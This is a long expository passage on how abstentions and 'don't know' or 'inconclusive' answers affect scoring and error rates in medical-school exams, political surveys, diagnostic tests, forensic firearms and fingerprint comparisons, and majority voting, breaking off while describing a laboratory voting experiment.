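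Measurement error is also an unlikely explanation. Among students with the same old score, those who used more question marks did better on the new test. Measurement error should have made them do worse, because old scores measured knowledge imperfectly and students who knew less generally used more question marks. At the same old score, students with more question marks should therefore have known slightly less. The same kind of error probably exaggerated the effect of caution in the radiology experiment, but here it should have made the effect look smaller.

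But low effort could produce the same pattern. A student who clicked the question mark to finish the old test quickly would have had to attempt every question on the new one, so their relative score would rise even if they had never been cautious.

The comparison is also observational. All the schools changed tests, so no group kept the question mark. Most of the new tests came months after the old ones. Measuring students against their peers removes the progress that everyone made, but students who used many question marks might also have studied harder and pulled ahead under any format. The new test's questions were also adapted to each student's level, and students could no longer move freely between them. A school therefore cannot use the coefficient of 0.47 to predict how much scores would change if it removed only the question mark.

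A cleaner comparison would use the 1,432 students at three schools who took both tests in the same period in May 2022, because they had little time to learn anything between the tests. Their two scores had a correlation of 0.83.

Van Wijk and colleagues expected the change to matter most for junior students, who used the question mark more and had less practice using it well. The decline from 0.47 to 0.22 fits that expectation. But each year contains different students, so the decline does not show that individual students improved. A standard deviation may also represent more question marks in the first year than in the fifth. If so, the coefficient could fall even if each question mark hid just as much knowledge.

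The researchers also sorted the students in each year into clusters with similar results. Within the fifth-year clusters, students who used more question marks mostly did worse on the new test, the reverse of the overall pattern. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that senior students had learned to use the question mark strategically, which hid gaps in their knowledge. This evidence is weak because the researchers used the new test scores to form the clusters, and grouping people by the outcome can distort or reverse a relationship within the groups. As a group, the 236 students in one fifth-year cluster fit the overall pattern. They rarely used the question mark, and they averaged 0.33 standard deviations above the mean on the old test but 0.10 below it on the new one, where everyone had to answer.

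A school that wants to measure only knowledge has good reason to drop the "don't know" option, especially if it can combine several tests to reduce the effect of luck. It is less certain that the option teaches students to recognise what they don't know. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students in later years were more likely than first-year students to guess and get the answer wrong, so years of practice with the option had apparently not taught them this. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest that schools wanting to assess self-knowledge could ask students how certain they are of each answer.

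### Hidden knowledge about politics

Political surveys often include factual questions, such as which party controls the legislature. Researchers usually count the right answers and treat "don't know" as wrong. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak and his colleagues argued that this underestimates what the public knows, because some people say "don't know" when they have partial knowledge. They also argued that willingness to guess depends on personality, which distorts comparisons between groups.

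In *Developing valid knowledge scales* (2001), Mondak compared ways of handling "don't know" using a 1998 pilot for a national election study and a survey around Tallahassee, Florida. He came to recommend multiple-choice questions without a "don't know" option, as in educational tests. *Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation* goes further and proposes eliminating the response altogether.

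To support Mondak's point, people who would have said "don't know" must do better than chance when forced to answer. If 300 of them must choose among three options, about 100 will be right even if none of them knows anything, so more right answers alone would not prove the point. Muijtjens and colleagues also compared forced answers with chance in Maastricht.

Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested the effect of discouraging "don't know" answers in randomised experiments in two national surveys. Their conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), was that this slightly increased measured knowledge when people had to supply their own answers. When people chose from a list, the increase was spurious, consistent with lucky guessing. They wrote that anyone looking for "large caches of hidden knowledge" should look elsewhere. They argued that surveys should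 not discourage "don't know" and that the only open question was whether to encourage it.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith had reached a similar result more directly in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007). They asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were statistically no better than chance.

A result like this can rule out a large amount of hidden knowledge more easily than a small amount. On true-or-false questions, a researcher needs roughly 800 withheld answers to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 55 percent accuracy, about the level in Maastricht, from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

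Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model to estimate how much knowledge each kind of response reflects. "Don't know" reflected less political knowledge than a wrong answer, both for people who scored high and for people who scored low on each of five major personality traits. This contradicts Mondak's view that people who say "don't know" typically know more than people who answer wrongly. It doesn't show that people who say "don't know" know nothing, since they could know less than people who answer wrongly and still guess slightly better than chance.

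The results also depend on who answers. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's test online. They again found no sign that people who chose "don't know" had hidden knowledge in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey, or on Google Surveys. But people who chose it on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, did.

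Brown and Pope attribute the difference to the quality checks that these workers regularly face, which teach them to avoid mistakes. People choose which platform to use, so other differences between the groups might also contribute. But the explanation fits the threshold model, in which people who expect to be penalized for errors withhold more of the answers they partly know. An ordinary survey has no penalty for wrong answers, so someone with a hunch has little reason to withhold it. The Maastricht students and the Mechanical Turk workers had more reason to be careful, and both groups withheld some knowledge.

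Research on financial knowledge has reached mixed conclusions on this question. In work collected in NEFE's *Efficacy in Measuring Financial Knowledge Dont Know Survey Responses*, Wilmarth, Kim and Pak found that neither encouraging people to answer nor paying them for right answers changed overall scores much. Seligman, however, concluded that people who say they don't know may know the answer.

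### Unequal guessing without hidden knowledge

Mondak's concern about comparisons between groups can be valid even if everyone who answers "don't know" really doesn't know. Suppose two groups each know the answers to 40 percent of a set of three-option questions. The first group guesses on half of the remaining questions and says "don't know" on the rest, while the second group never guesses. The first group will get 50 percent right and the second 40 percent, although both groups know the same amount.

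Forcing everyone to answer removes this false gap, since both groups would then get 60 percent right, but it adds luck to everyone's score. Discouraging everyone from guessing also removes the gap if both groups comply. Pew Research Center asked people for their best guess in its surveys of science knowledge and did not offer a DK option. It acknowledged that an analysis of the General Social Survey had suggested that discouraging guesses may measure understanding better, because some guesses will be right by luck.

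Analysts can instead try to correct for guessing afterwards. The model in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* assumes that people either know an answer and always get it right, or don't know it and may guess. These assumptions make the correction simple but exclude partial knowledge. In the Maastricht exams, such a model would attribute the extra accuracy of forced answers either to full knowledge held by a few students or to unusually good luck.

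A "don't know" option also provides information about the people who do answer. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the percentage of people saying "don't know" explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the people who answered were. Forcing everyone to answer makes it harder to tell which questions people found difficult, unless the survey also asks how sure they are.

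## Inconclusive readings in medical diagnosis and forensic examination

A radiologist who cannot tell whether a shadow is a tumour can order another scan, so an "inconclusive" reading may lead to the right answer later, whereas a student who answers "don't know" just gives up a mark. Forensic examiners also use an "inconclusive" category, but they and their critics disagree about whether to count it as a right answer, a wrong one or neither. In one large study of bullet comparisons, an error rate ranges from less than 1 percent to 66 percent depending on how inconclusive answers are counted.

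### Why doctors keep a third category

The Western blot, a blood test for HIV, shows proteins as bands. A laboratory reports "positive" only if the bands meet set criteria. A sample with bands that don't meet them is "indeterminate". If the laboratory had to call these samples positive or negative, it would tell some uninfected people that they had HIV, or some infected people that they did not. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that inconclusive results usually lead doctors to repeat the test or use a more invasive or expensive one, and the delay can affect the patient.

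Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, distinguished three kinds of result that are neither positive nor negative. An *uninterpretable* result comes from an inadequate test, such as a contaminated urine sample. An *intermediate* result is stronger evidence of disease than a negative result but weaker than a positive one. An *indeterminate* result leaves the probability of disease where it was. The likelihood ratio expresses the difference between the last two:

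$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{share of ill people who get this result}}{\text{share of healthy people who get this result}}$$

For an indeterminate result the ratio is about 1, because ill and healthy people get it equally often.

A laboratory can repeat a urine test if the sample was contaminated. When a properly performed test is inconclusive, repeating it will probably give the same result unless the disease has progressed, so the doctor may need a different test. Even a failed test can be informative. Shinkins and colleagues describe a study of heart scans in which heavy calcium deposits on a valve made the image harder to interpret, so the failures were related to the patients' condition.

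### Six ways to score the same readings

Suppose radiologists read scans from 100 people with a disease and 100 without it, and may call a scan inconclusive.

| Reading | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 4 |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 20 |
| Negative | 8 | 76 |

The usual measures of accuracy are *sensitivity*, the share of ill people the test identifies as ill, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. Both require every reading to be positive or negative, so analysts must decide what to do with inconclusive readings.

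| Treatment of the 40 inconclusive readings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 95% |
| Count them as errors | 72% | 76% |
| Count them as positive | 92% | 76% |
| Count them as negative | 72% | 96% |
| Count them as correct | 92% | 96% |
| Make the radiologists choose, if they are right 65 percent of the time | 85% | 89% |

The radiologists see equally well in every row. Leaving out the inconclusive readings measures their accuracy on the 80 percent of patients for whom they give a definite reading. Forcing them to give a definite reading for the other patients lowers that accuracy but adds 26 correct readings and 14 wrong ones.

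These rows don't include the benefit of a follow-up test. If a second test is right for 95 percent of the 40 unclear cases, the final sensitivity is 91 percent and specificity 95 percent. Compared with forced readings, retesting the unclear cases prevents 12 errors and requires 40 extra tests.

Screening requires more second tests for each ill person found, because few of the people screened are ill. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, the same rates produce 2,000 inconclusive scans, 1,980 of them from healthy people. The clinic would need 2,000 second tests to find 19 ill people. Forced readings would find 13 without further tests, but would wrongly label 693 healthy people as ill, compared with 99 after the second test.

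Simel and colleagues proposed that researchers always publish the full six-cell table, so that readers can calculate whichever figures they need. Shinkins and colleagues would keep uninterpretable and missing results out of the table and report them separately with their causes. STARD, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results. According to the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, such results can make up as much as 40 percent of all results, and ignoring them biases estimates of accuracy unless they occur at random. The guidance permits several treatments, including a "worst case" that counts them all as errors and a "best case" that counts them all as correct.

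Many researchers have not followed this advice. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that only 35 percent of the studies reported inconclusive results adequately.

Their main example is Blick and colleagues' study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer.

| CT result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
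| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Without the inconclusive scans, sensitivity is 94 percent, specificity rounds to 100 percent, and 99 percent of people with a positive result have cancer. Shinkins and colleagues argue that inconclusive scans should count as positive if CT is to replace the flexible camera that doctors usually use first to examine the bladder, because these patients would still need a more invasive examination with a rigid camera. Specificity then falls to 83 percent, and only 58 percent of people counted as positive have cancer.

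*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the worst-case count, under the name "intention to diagnose", to avoid overstating accuracy. For CT urography, this would lower sensitivity to 88 percent by counting the ten people with cancer and an inconclusive scan as missed. But doctors who then examined those ten people could still find the cancer. The worst-case count is useful as a limit on how bad a test could be, but the count based on how patients are treated is a better guide to using the test.

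An inconclusive scan lowered the probability that a patient had cancer, but not enough to send the patient home. Of the people who had one, 9 percent had cancer, compared with 20 percent of all patients and 1.6 percent of those with a negative scan. The likelihood ratio was about 0.4, so these results were intermediate in Simel and colleagues' sense.

### Graded readings instead of a forced yes or no

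Readers can also report how likely disease seems on a scale, such as "definitely absent", "probably absent", "unsure", "probably present" and "definitely present". Analysts can choose the cut-off for a positive result later. In a study of MRI scans for torn knee cartilage that Shinkins and colleagues cite, specificity ranged from 47 to 94 percent depending on where the cut-off fell on a five-grade scale.

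Perception researchers use an ROC curve to plot hits against false alarms. For a diagnostic test, the hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people the test calls ill). In the example with 200 patients, counting only positive readings gives a sensitivity of 72 percent and a false-positive rate of 4 percent. Counting inconclusive readings as positive too raises these to 92 and 24 percent. Connecting these two points and the graph's bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.908. So if one ill and one healthy patient were picked at random, the ill patient would have the more suspicious reading about 91 percent of the time, with ties counting as half.

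Suppose the radiologists also said which way they leaned on each inconclusive scan, and were right 65 percent of the time. The area under the ROC curve would rise slightly, to 0.914. Graded readings like these record both the leaning and the doubt. A forced yes or no also records the leanings but mixes them with the confident answers, so nobody can tell which 40 patients need a second test.

Even with grades, a doctor must still choose which patients to treat or test again. The area under the curve also gives weight to cut-offs that no clinic would use. Shinkins and colleagues favour reporting a separate likelihood ratio for each range of results on a numerical test, which lets a doctor interpret a patient's result without first turning it into a yes or no.

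### Pooling readings from several clinicians

A hospital can also deal with doubt by asking more people. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* used answers from an online training platform to simulate groups of readers. Individual experts were more accurate than individual non-experts, but the average expert was no more accurate than a group of eight non-experts. For some diagnoses, groups of three to eight non-experts detected more cases than the average expert.

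The platform did not ask readers how confident they were, so the researchers treated a reader as unsure of any answer that took longer than that reader's average. Including these slow answers did not make groups more accurate, and it made small groups less accurate on average. The researchers suggest leaving such answers out when clinics pool diagnoses remotely.

That suggestion needs more evidence. A slow answer may come from a careful reader or a distracted one. If readers are slow mainly on difficult lesions, removing slow answers leaves the fewest opinions on the cases that need them most. In Ackerman's experiments, the answers people withheld on word analogies were right more often than chance, so unsure answers can still be useful. A direct test would let some clinicians pass on a case and require others to answer, then compare the pooled diagnoses.

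Pooling also helped in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a pair of studies of X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. Adding independent ratings raised both sensitivity and specificity, so the gain did not come simply from calling more patients ill. Groups usually beat their average member, but they beat their best member only when the members were about equally skilled. If a clinic knows that one reader is much more accurate than the others, it may do better to rely on that reader.

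Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis can list several possible conditions instead of abstaining. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined such lists from an online project. Even groups of two physicians were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields.

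Referring uncertain cases to a colleague works only if readers recognise which cases they are likely to get wrong. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of possible facial melanomas, found that readers who were confident and thought a case easy were not always the most accurate. If a clinic collects a diagnosis and a confidence rating for every case, it can test a rule such as "refer every case below 60 percent confidence" in advance by calculating how many errors the rule would catch and how many correct diagnoses it would send for unnecessary review. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, collected both kinds of data from 68 medical students, residents and dermatologists who each viewed 50 skin images.

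### Fingerprints, bullets and the missing error rate

Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with marks on one fired from a suspect's gun. They report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (a different gun) or an inconclusive result. Fingerprint examiners use similar categories.

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) note in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that, under a Supreme Court ruling, US judges should ordinarily consider the "known or potential rate of error" of such evidence when deciding whether to admit it. Researchers estimate that rate with *black-box studies*, which send examiners pairs of items whose origin the researchers know and record the examiners' conclusions but not their reasoning.

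In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, one of the largest studies of its kind, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested 173 volunteer examiners for the FBI. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that tend to leave ambiguous marks. All the items in a comparison came from the same make and model of gun, so examiners could not rule out a match by noticing a different type of barrel. The results for bullets fit the same three-way table that doctors use.

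| Conclusion | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 |

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, calculated how different scoring methods affect the results of this study and of a 2011 study of 169 fingerprint examiners. The table shows their fingerprint results beside rates calculated from the bullet counts above. "Different source" means that the two items came from different guns or fingers.

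| Treatment of inconclusives | Bullets, different source | Bullets, same source | Fingerprints, different source | Fingerprints, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the total, but not as errors | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Counted as errors | 66.2% | 23.4% | 21% | 55% |

Both original studies used the first method, which always gives the lowest rate. Leaving out inconclusives changes the rate less when they are rare. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) found that leaving them out raised the rate of false matches in a study of handwriting examiners only from 3.1 to 3.6 percent.

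### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be an error because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Bullets hit walls, corrode and get stepped on, so their marks may not support any conclusion, and an examiner who says so is reporting the evidence correctly. The option also prevents false identifications, which can help convict an innocent person. Adding inconclusives to the count of false identifications would therefore mix serious mistakes with sensible attempts to avoid them.

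Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives'*, reaches the same view for a slightly different reason. He calls an inconclusive answer a void because the examiner has abstained from making a statement that could be true or false. Calling it an error requires a further judgment that the examiner should have given a conclusive answer, and knowing where the bullet came from cannot settle that. An inconclusive answer is therefore not correct either.

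Critics reply that keeping inconclusive answers in the total without counting them as errors treats them as correct in practice. Suppose an examiner gives ten verdicts and gets one wrong, for an error rate of 10 percent. If the examiner also answers "inconclusive" on 90 other pairs, the rate falls to 1 percent, although the verdicts are no more reliable. Someone who answers "inconclusive" every time has an error rate of zero. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, respond that inconclusives do not count as correct when researchers calculate how often examiners reach the right verdict. That is true, and a reader who sees both rates will notice an examiner who never reaches a verdict, but a juror who hears only the error rate will not.

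In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), the statistician Maria Cuellar compares an examiner to a student and says she would not mark "inconclusive" as a right answer on her test. The comparison works best when the evidence has enough detail for a verdict. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dror and Langenburg's argument that examiners should not have the option of answering "inconclusive" in such cases, because it offers an "easy way out". The comparison is weaker for a badly damaged bullet, which may not have enough detail for a verdict, whereas a teacher normally sets questions that a good student can answer.

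To apply this distinction, researchers need to know which pairs had enough detail. A panel of experts can be wrong about this. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 cases in which an examiner reported a match but the consensus was that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them. These cases were unusual, but they show that agreement among experts cannot replace a known answer.

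### Separating difficult items from cautious examiners

Luby and Kadane look at the pattern of answers to find out why examiners answer "inconclusive". They imagine two studies in which eight examiners each judge four pairs and a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In one, two examiners answer "inconclusive" every time and the others never do. In the other, all eight examiners find the same pair inconclusive. The first pattern suggests that some examiners are more cautious than others, and the second suggests that the pair is difficult.

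Real data fall in between, so they calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much it varies between items:

$$r = \frac{\text{variance between examiners}}{\text{variance between examiners} + \text{variance between items}}$$

They then count a share *r* of the inconclusives as failures, along with the wrong verdicts. For fingerprints from different fingers, *r* was 0.155, which gives a failure rate of 3.3 percent. For bullets from different guns, among examiners willing to eliminate a gun based on fine marks, *r* was 0.74 and the failure rate was 43 percent. A statistical model that accounts for examiners having judged different items raises these rates to 4.2 and 51 percent.

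The contrast between the fields is useful, but the failure rate is harder to interpret. If every examiner avoided a verdict on an easy pair, they would not disagree, and the method would attribute the inconclusives to the pair. If a researcher used only pairs of similar difficulty, the variance between items would shrink and *r* would rise, even if the examiners behaved as before. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that the mix of items affects the ratio, and Monson and colleagues used a single brand of ammunition. Biedermann also objects that calling a share of inconclusives "potential errors" applies to the whole study an idea that makes no sense for any single answer.

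Examiners vary widely in their caution, however. Some in the bullet study never answered "inconclusive", and others did so more than 90 percent of the time. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains this using signal detection theory, in which an examiner has one criterion for identification and another for elimination. An examiner who sets the two further apart gives fewer verdicts and makes fewer mistakes, without being any better at telling whether bullets match. Laboratory rules can also reduce the number of verdicts. About 7 percent of the examiners in the bullet study worked under policies that did not allow them to eliminate a gun on fine marks alone. For them, "inconclusive" could mean that they had seen clear differences but were not permitted to eliminate the gun. Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*,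 also found large differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different training and reporting norms.

### Examiners who know they are being tested

A low error rate in a study is weak evidence of a low error rate in real cases if examiners are more cautious when someone is checking their answers. Suppose an examiner in a study judges 100 pairs from different guns, calls 50 inconclusive and makes one false identification. In real cases, the same examiner judges 100 equally difficult pairs but calls only 20 inconclusive. If five of the 30 extra verdicts are false identifications, the error rate rises from 1 to 6 percent of all pairs.

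Undark reports some evidence that firearms examiners reach inconclusive results more often in studies than in casework. Examiners in a 2022 survey said that about 20 percent of their real cases were inconclusive, whereas the rate in some studies exceeded 50 percent. But the survey relied on examiners' own estimates, and Monson and colleagues deliberately used pairs that were harder than most casework, which could explain the gap.

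More direct evidence comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, which has mixed mock cases into its examiners' normal work since 2015. Examiners knew about the mock cases but not which ones they were. The laboratory offered a gift card to anyone who spotted one and charged a dollar to anyone who wrongly flagged a real case. One examiner spotted a mock case because the gun smelled too old for a recent crime. In a 2025 analysis, Nicholas Scurich and colleagues reported that examiners who had spotted a mock case were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive".

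The threshold model predicts this when errors carry a larger penalty and abstentions carry none. But only three of 11 examiners spotted mock cases, and the cases they spotted were not a random sample. Those examiners might have been more cautious anyway, or the mock cases that looked artificial might have been harder to judge. The journal that published the analysis opened an investigation after complaints about it. In a stronger test, researchers would tell a random half of the examiners that a case was mock and compare their answers with the other half's.

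Other problems make the true error rate uncertain however researchers count inconclusive answers. Cuellar and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 validation studies and judged their flaws serious enough to invalidate them. For instance, the examiners who volunteer may be better than the average examiner. Cuellar told Undark that the real rate could be close to the published one or very different from it.

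### What an inconclusive result tells a court

A juror who hears about an identification wants to know how much more often examiners report one when the gun is the right one than when it is the wrong one. In the bullet study, examiners reported identifications for 76.6 percent of bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.7 percent of pairs from different guns, a likelihood ratio of about 109. Calculating this ratio does not require deciding whether an inconclusive answer is right or wrong.

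The same calculation works for inconclusive answers, which Monson and colleagues recorded in three grades.

| Conclusion | Same gun | Different guns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | 109 |
| Inconclusive, with some agreement in the fine marks | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
| Inconclusive, with neither agreement nor disagreement | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| Inconclusive, with disagreement in the fine marks | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 |
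| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 |

For bullets, an inconclusive answer that noted disagreement in the marks was almost as good evidence of a different gun as an elimination. An inconclusive answer that noted some agreement was no evidence either way, although a juror could easily take it as a near match. For cartridge cases, that same answer favoured a match by about two to one. If analysts treat the five conclusions for bullets as a graded scale, the area under the ROC curve is about 0.93, so examiners can distinguish same-gun and different-gun pairs fairly well even though they often decline to give a verdict.

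These figures combine examiners with different thresholds and apply only to the difficult pairs in this study. Some of the answers in the fourth row also came from examiners whose laboratories did not allow them to eliminate a gun based on fine marks. But the figures support a complaint from critics reported in *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* (Cramer, 2023). When mismatches are more likely than matches to be called "inconclusive", evidence that favours the defendant disappears from the record. According to Luby and Kadane, prosecutors may even present an inconclusive result as a sign of guilt. In the fingerprint study, however, inconclusive answers were about twice as common for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers, so a court cannot apply one field's interpretation to another.

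NIST, the US standards agency, has published recommendations that examiners report whether they followed an approved method and how that method performed on samples similar to the evidence in the case. For a badly damaged bullet, they would report how the method performed on damaged bullets rather than its average performance on all bullets. Biedermann wants to replace the three categories with a continuous scale of how strongly the marks support one origin over the other. A poor-quality print would then receive a weak score instead of an "inconclusive".

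## Combining judgments when some people abstain

A simple majority vote counts an unsure doctor's guess as much as a confident specialist's diagnosis. A group may therefore do better if its unsure members abstain, but it may also lose information, since unsure people often have partial knowledge.

### One majority vote, worked twice

Suppose 15 people vote on whether a painting is a forgery. Five of them are each right 80 percent of the time, and the other ten have no idea. Their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If the ten abstain, the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

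$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2+\binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2+0.8^5\approx 0.94$$

If five experts and ten people who toss coins all have to answer, the majority of the 15 is right only 80 percent of the time. On average, four experts vote for the right answer and one votes against it, a lead of three votes. The ten coin tosses don't change the average lead, but they typically move the actual lead by about three votes in either direction, which is often enough to overturn it.

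Now suppose the ten have partial knowledge and are right 65 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 is right 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than a vote of the five experts alone. The ten add three votes to the correct answer's average lead, while their votes vary by chance about as much as before.

So unsure people must beat chance by enough to make up for the noise they add, which in this example means being right about 63 percent of the time. When the Maastricht medical students had to replace their "don't know" answers, they were right about 55 percent of the time. Ten voters with that accuracy would lower the group's accuracy from 94 to 87 percent.

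Group size matters too. If 300 people who were right 55 percent of the time joined the five experts, the majority would be right about 97 percent of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If voters err independently and are each right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends this guarantee to voters who first learn how reliable they are and then abstain if their confidence is too low.

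### Weighting votes by confidence

A collector who knows how reliable each person is doesn't have to choose between counting a vote fully and ignoring it. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that if a person is right with probability *p*, the best weight for their vote is proportional to

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Weighting each answer by the natural log of the odds that the person is right assumes that errors are independent and that the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, someone who is right 65 percent of the time gets 0.62, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time gets 1.39.

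In one example, two people are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than either of the two more accurate people alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time. Those weights give the group the answer of the two more accurate people when they agree, and the majority answer of the other three when they don't.

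The table applies the same weights to the painting.

| The other ten people | Five experts alone | All 15, equal votes | All 15, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss coins | 94.2% | 79.7% | 94.2% |
| Right 65 percent of the time | 94.2% | 95.2% | 96.3% |

On average, accurate weights never do worse than abstention. Abstention is equivalent to one possible set of weights, with zero for the people who abstain and an equal weight for everyone else, and the best weights do at least as well as any other set.

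The argument assumes that the collector knows how reliable people are. Suppose the ten say they are 65 percent sure but are really guessing at random. If the collector believes them, the group is right 91.1 percent of the time, which is less often than if the ten had abstained.

Errors also have to be independent. If the ten have all read the same article about the painting, they may be right together 65 percent of the time and wrong together the rest. The same weights are then only 76 percent accurate, because the collector has counted one opinion ten times. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping such people into a bloc and giving the bloc a single weight. Here the bloc could never outvote the experts, and accuracy would return to 94.2 percent.

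Finally, forcing people to answer must not change how hard they try. If having to answer every question tired the experts and lowered their accuracy from 80 to 75 percent, even the best weights for all 15 people would give a group accuracy of only 93.9 percent. That is slightly worse than five fresh experts who could skip the questions they didn't know.

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, conclude that collectors should let people skip questions but not ask how confident they are. In their model, online workers answer several yes-or-no questions that together classify an object. Workers who answer more questions get more weight, and the weights also depend on the crowd's average accuracy, which the collector has to estimate. Confidence ratings on a four-point scale gave a poor estimate. If nearly everyone chose the top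 level, 75 to 100 percent, the estimate was 87.5 percent even when the workers were almost always right.

This is a good reason not to estimate a crowd's average accuracy from coarse ratings, but the ratings can still be useful. Li and Varshney's formula doesn't weight answers by the confidence reported with them. In the painting example, two levels such as "fairly sure" and "leaning" would be enough to reach 96.3 percent if the collector knew how often people at each level were right.

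If people who skip less get more weight, someone who guesses at every question gets the most. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) considers discarding all the answers of workers who never skip, which removes the guessers but also anyone who knew every answer.

Confidence can also help a collector decide how many people to ask. *Making the wisdom of crowds efficient — with confidence* tested rules that decide when to stop adding people to a case based on how confident the earlier ones were. On seven datasets, including cancer diagnoses and false news stories, these rules could match or beat methods that asked a fixed number of people, while using fewer people.

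### The swing voter's curse

In an election, every vote has the same weight, but voters who think they know less than others can, and sometimes should, give themselves a weight of zero by abstaining.

Suppose the five experts vote on the painting and only one of the ten less reliable people joins them, with a coin toss to settle ties. The newcomer's vote can change the result only if the experts split three to two. In such splits the three are right four times as often as the two, so the newcomer would need to be right more than 80 percent of the time to improve the result. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time lowers the group's accuracy from 94.2 to 92.3 percent. At least six such people would have to vote for the group to do better than the experts alone. Whether one unsure person should abstain therefore depends on what the others do.

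*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes a case in which people should abstain even though they are nearly sure which option is better. Voters must choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. They all want the alternative if the cost is low and the status quo if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90 percent chance it is high.

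Uninformed voters can do better by abstaining than by all supporting the status quo, even though supporting it seems the obvious choice. If they all support it, one uninformed vote can change the result only when some people have voted for the alternative. Informed voters do that only when the cost is low, so the uninformed vote matters only when it is wrong. The uninformed voters can't all vote for the alternative either, because each of them would then prefer to switch back to the status quo. If they abstain, the informed voters decide. With one informed voter and two uninformed ones, the group is right 90 percent of the time if both uninformed voters support the status quo, and always right if both abstain.

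Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue that people who are already in the voting booth may leave parts of the ballot blank to let better-informed voters decide. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain the difference. Some of the people who skipped the amendment may have been leaving the decision to better-informed voters, but others may not have understood it or cared about it.

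The argument also applies to voters who have some information. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, everyone has some evidence for one side, but many people abstain because others are better informed. The argument requires abstainers to want the same outcome as the people who decide. For example, someone unsure about the estate tax may have good reason not to leave the decision to better-informed people who are also much richer.

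### Testing the curse in a laboratory

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) tested whether people abstain as the theory predicts. They had 56 Princeton students vote in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Each jar held eight balls, two of them in a colour that identified the jar. Each student privately saw one ball, and so had a 25 percent chance of learning the answer. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and five cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted.

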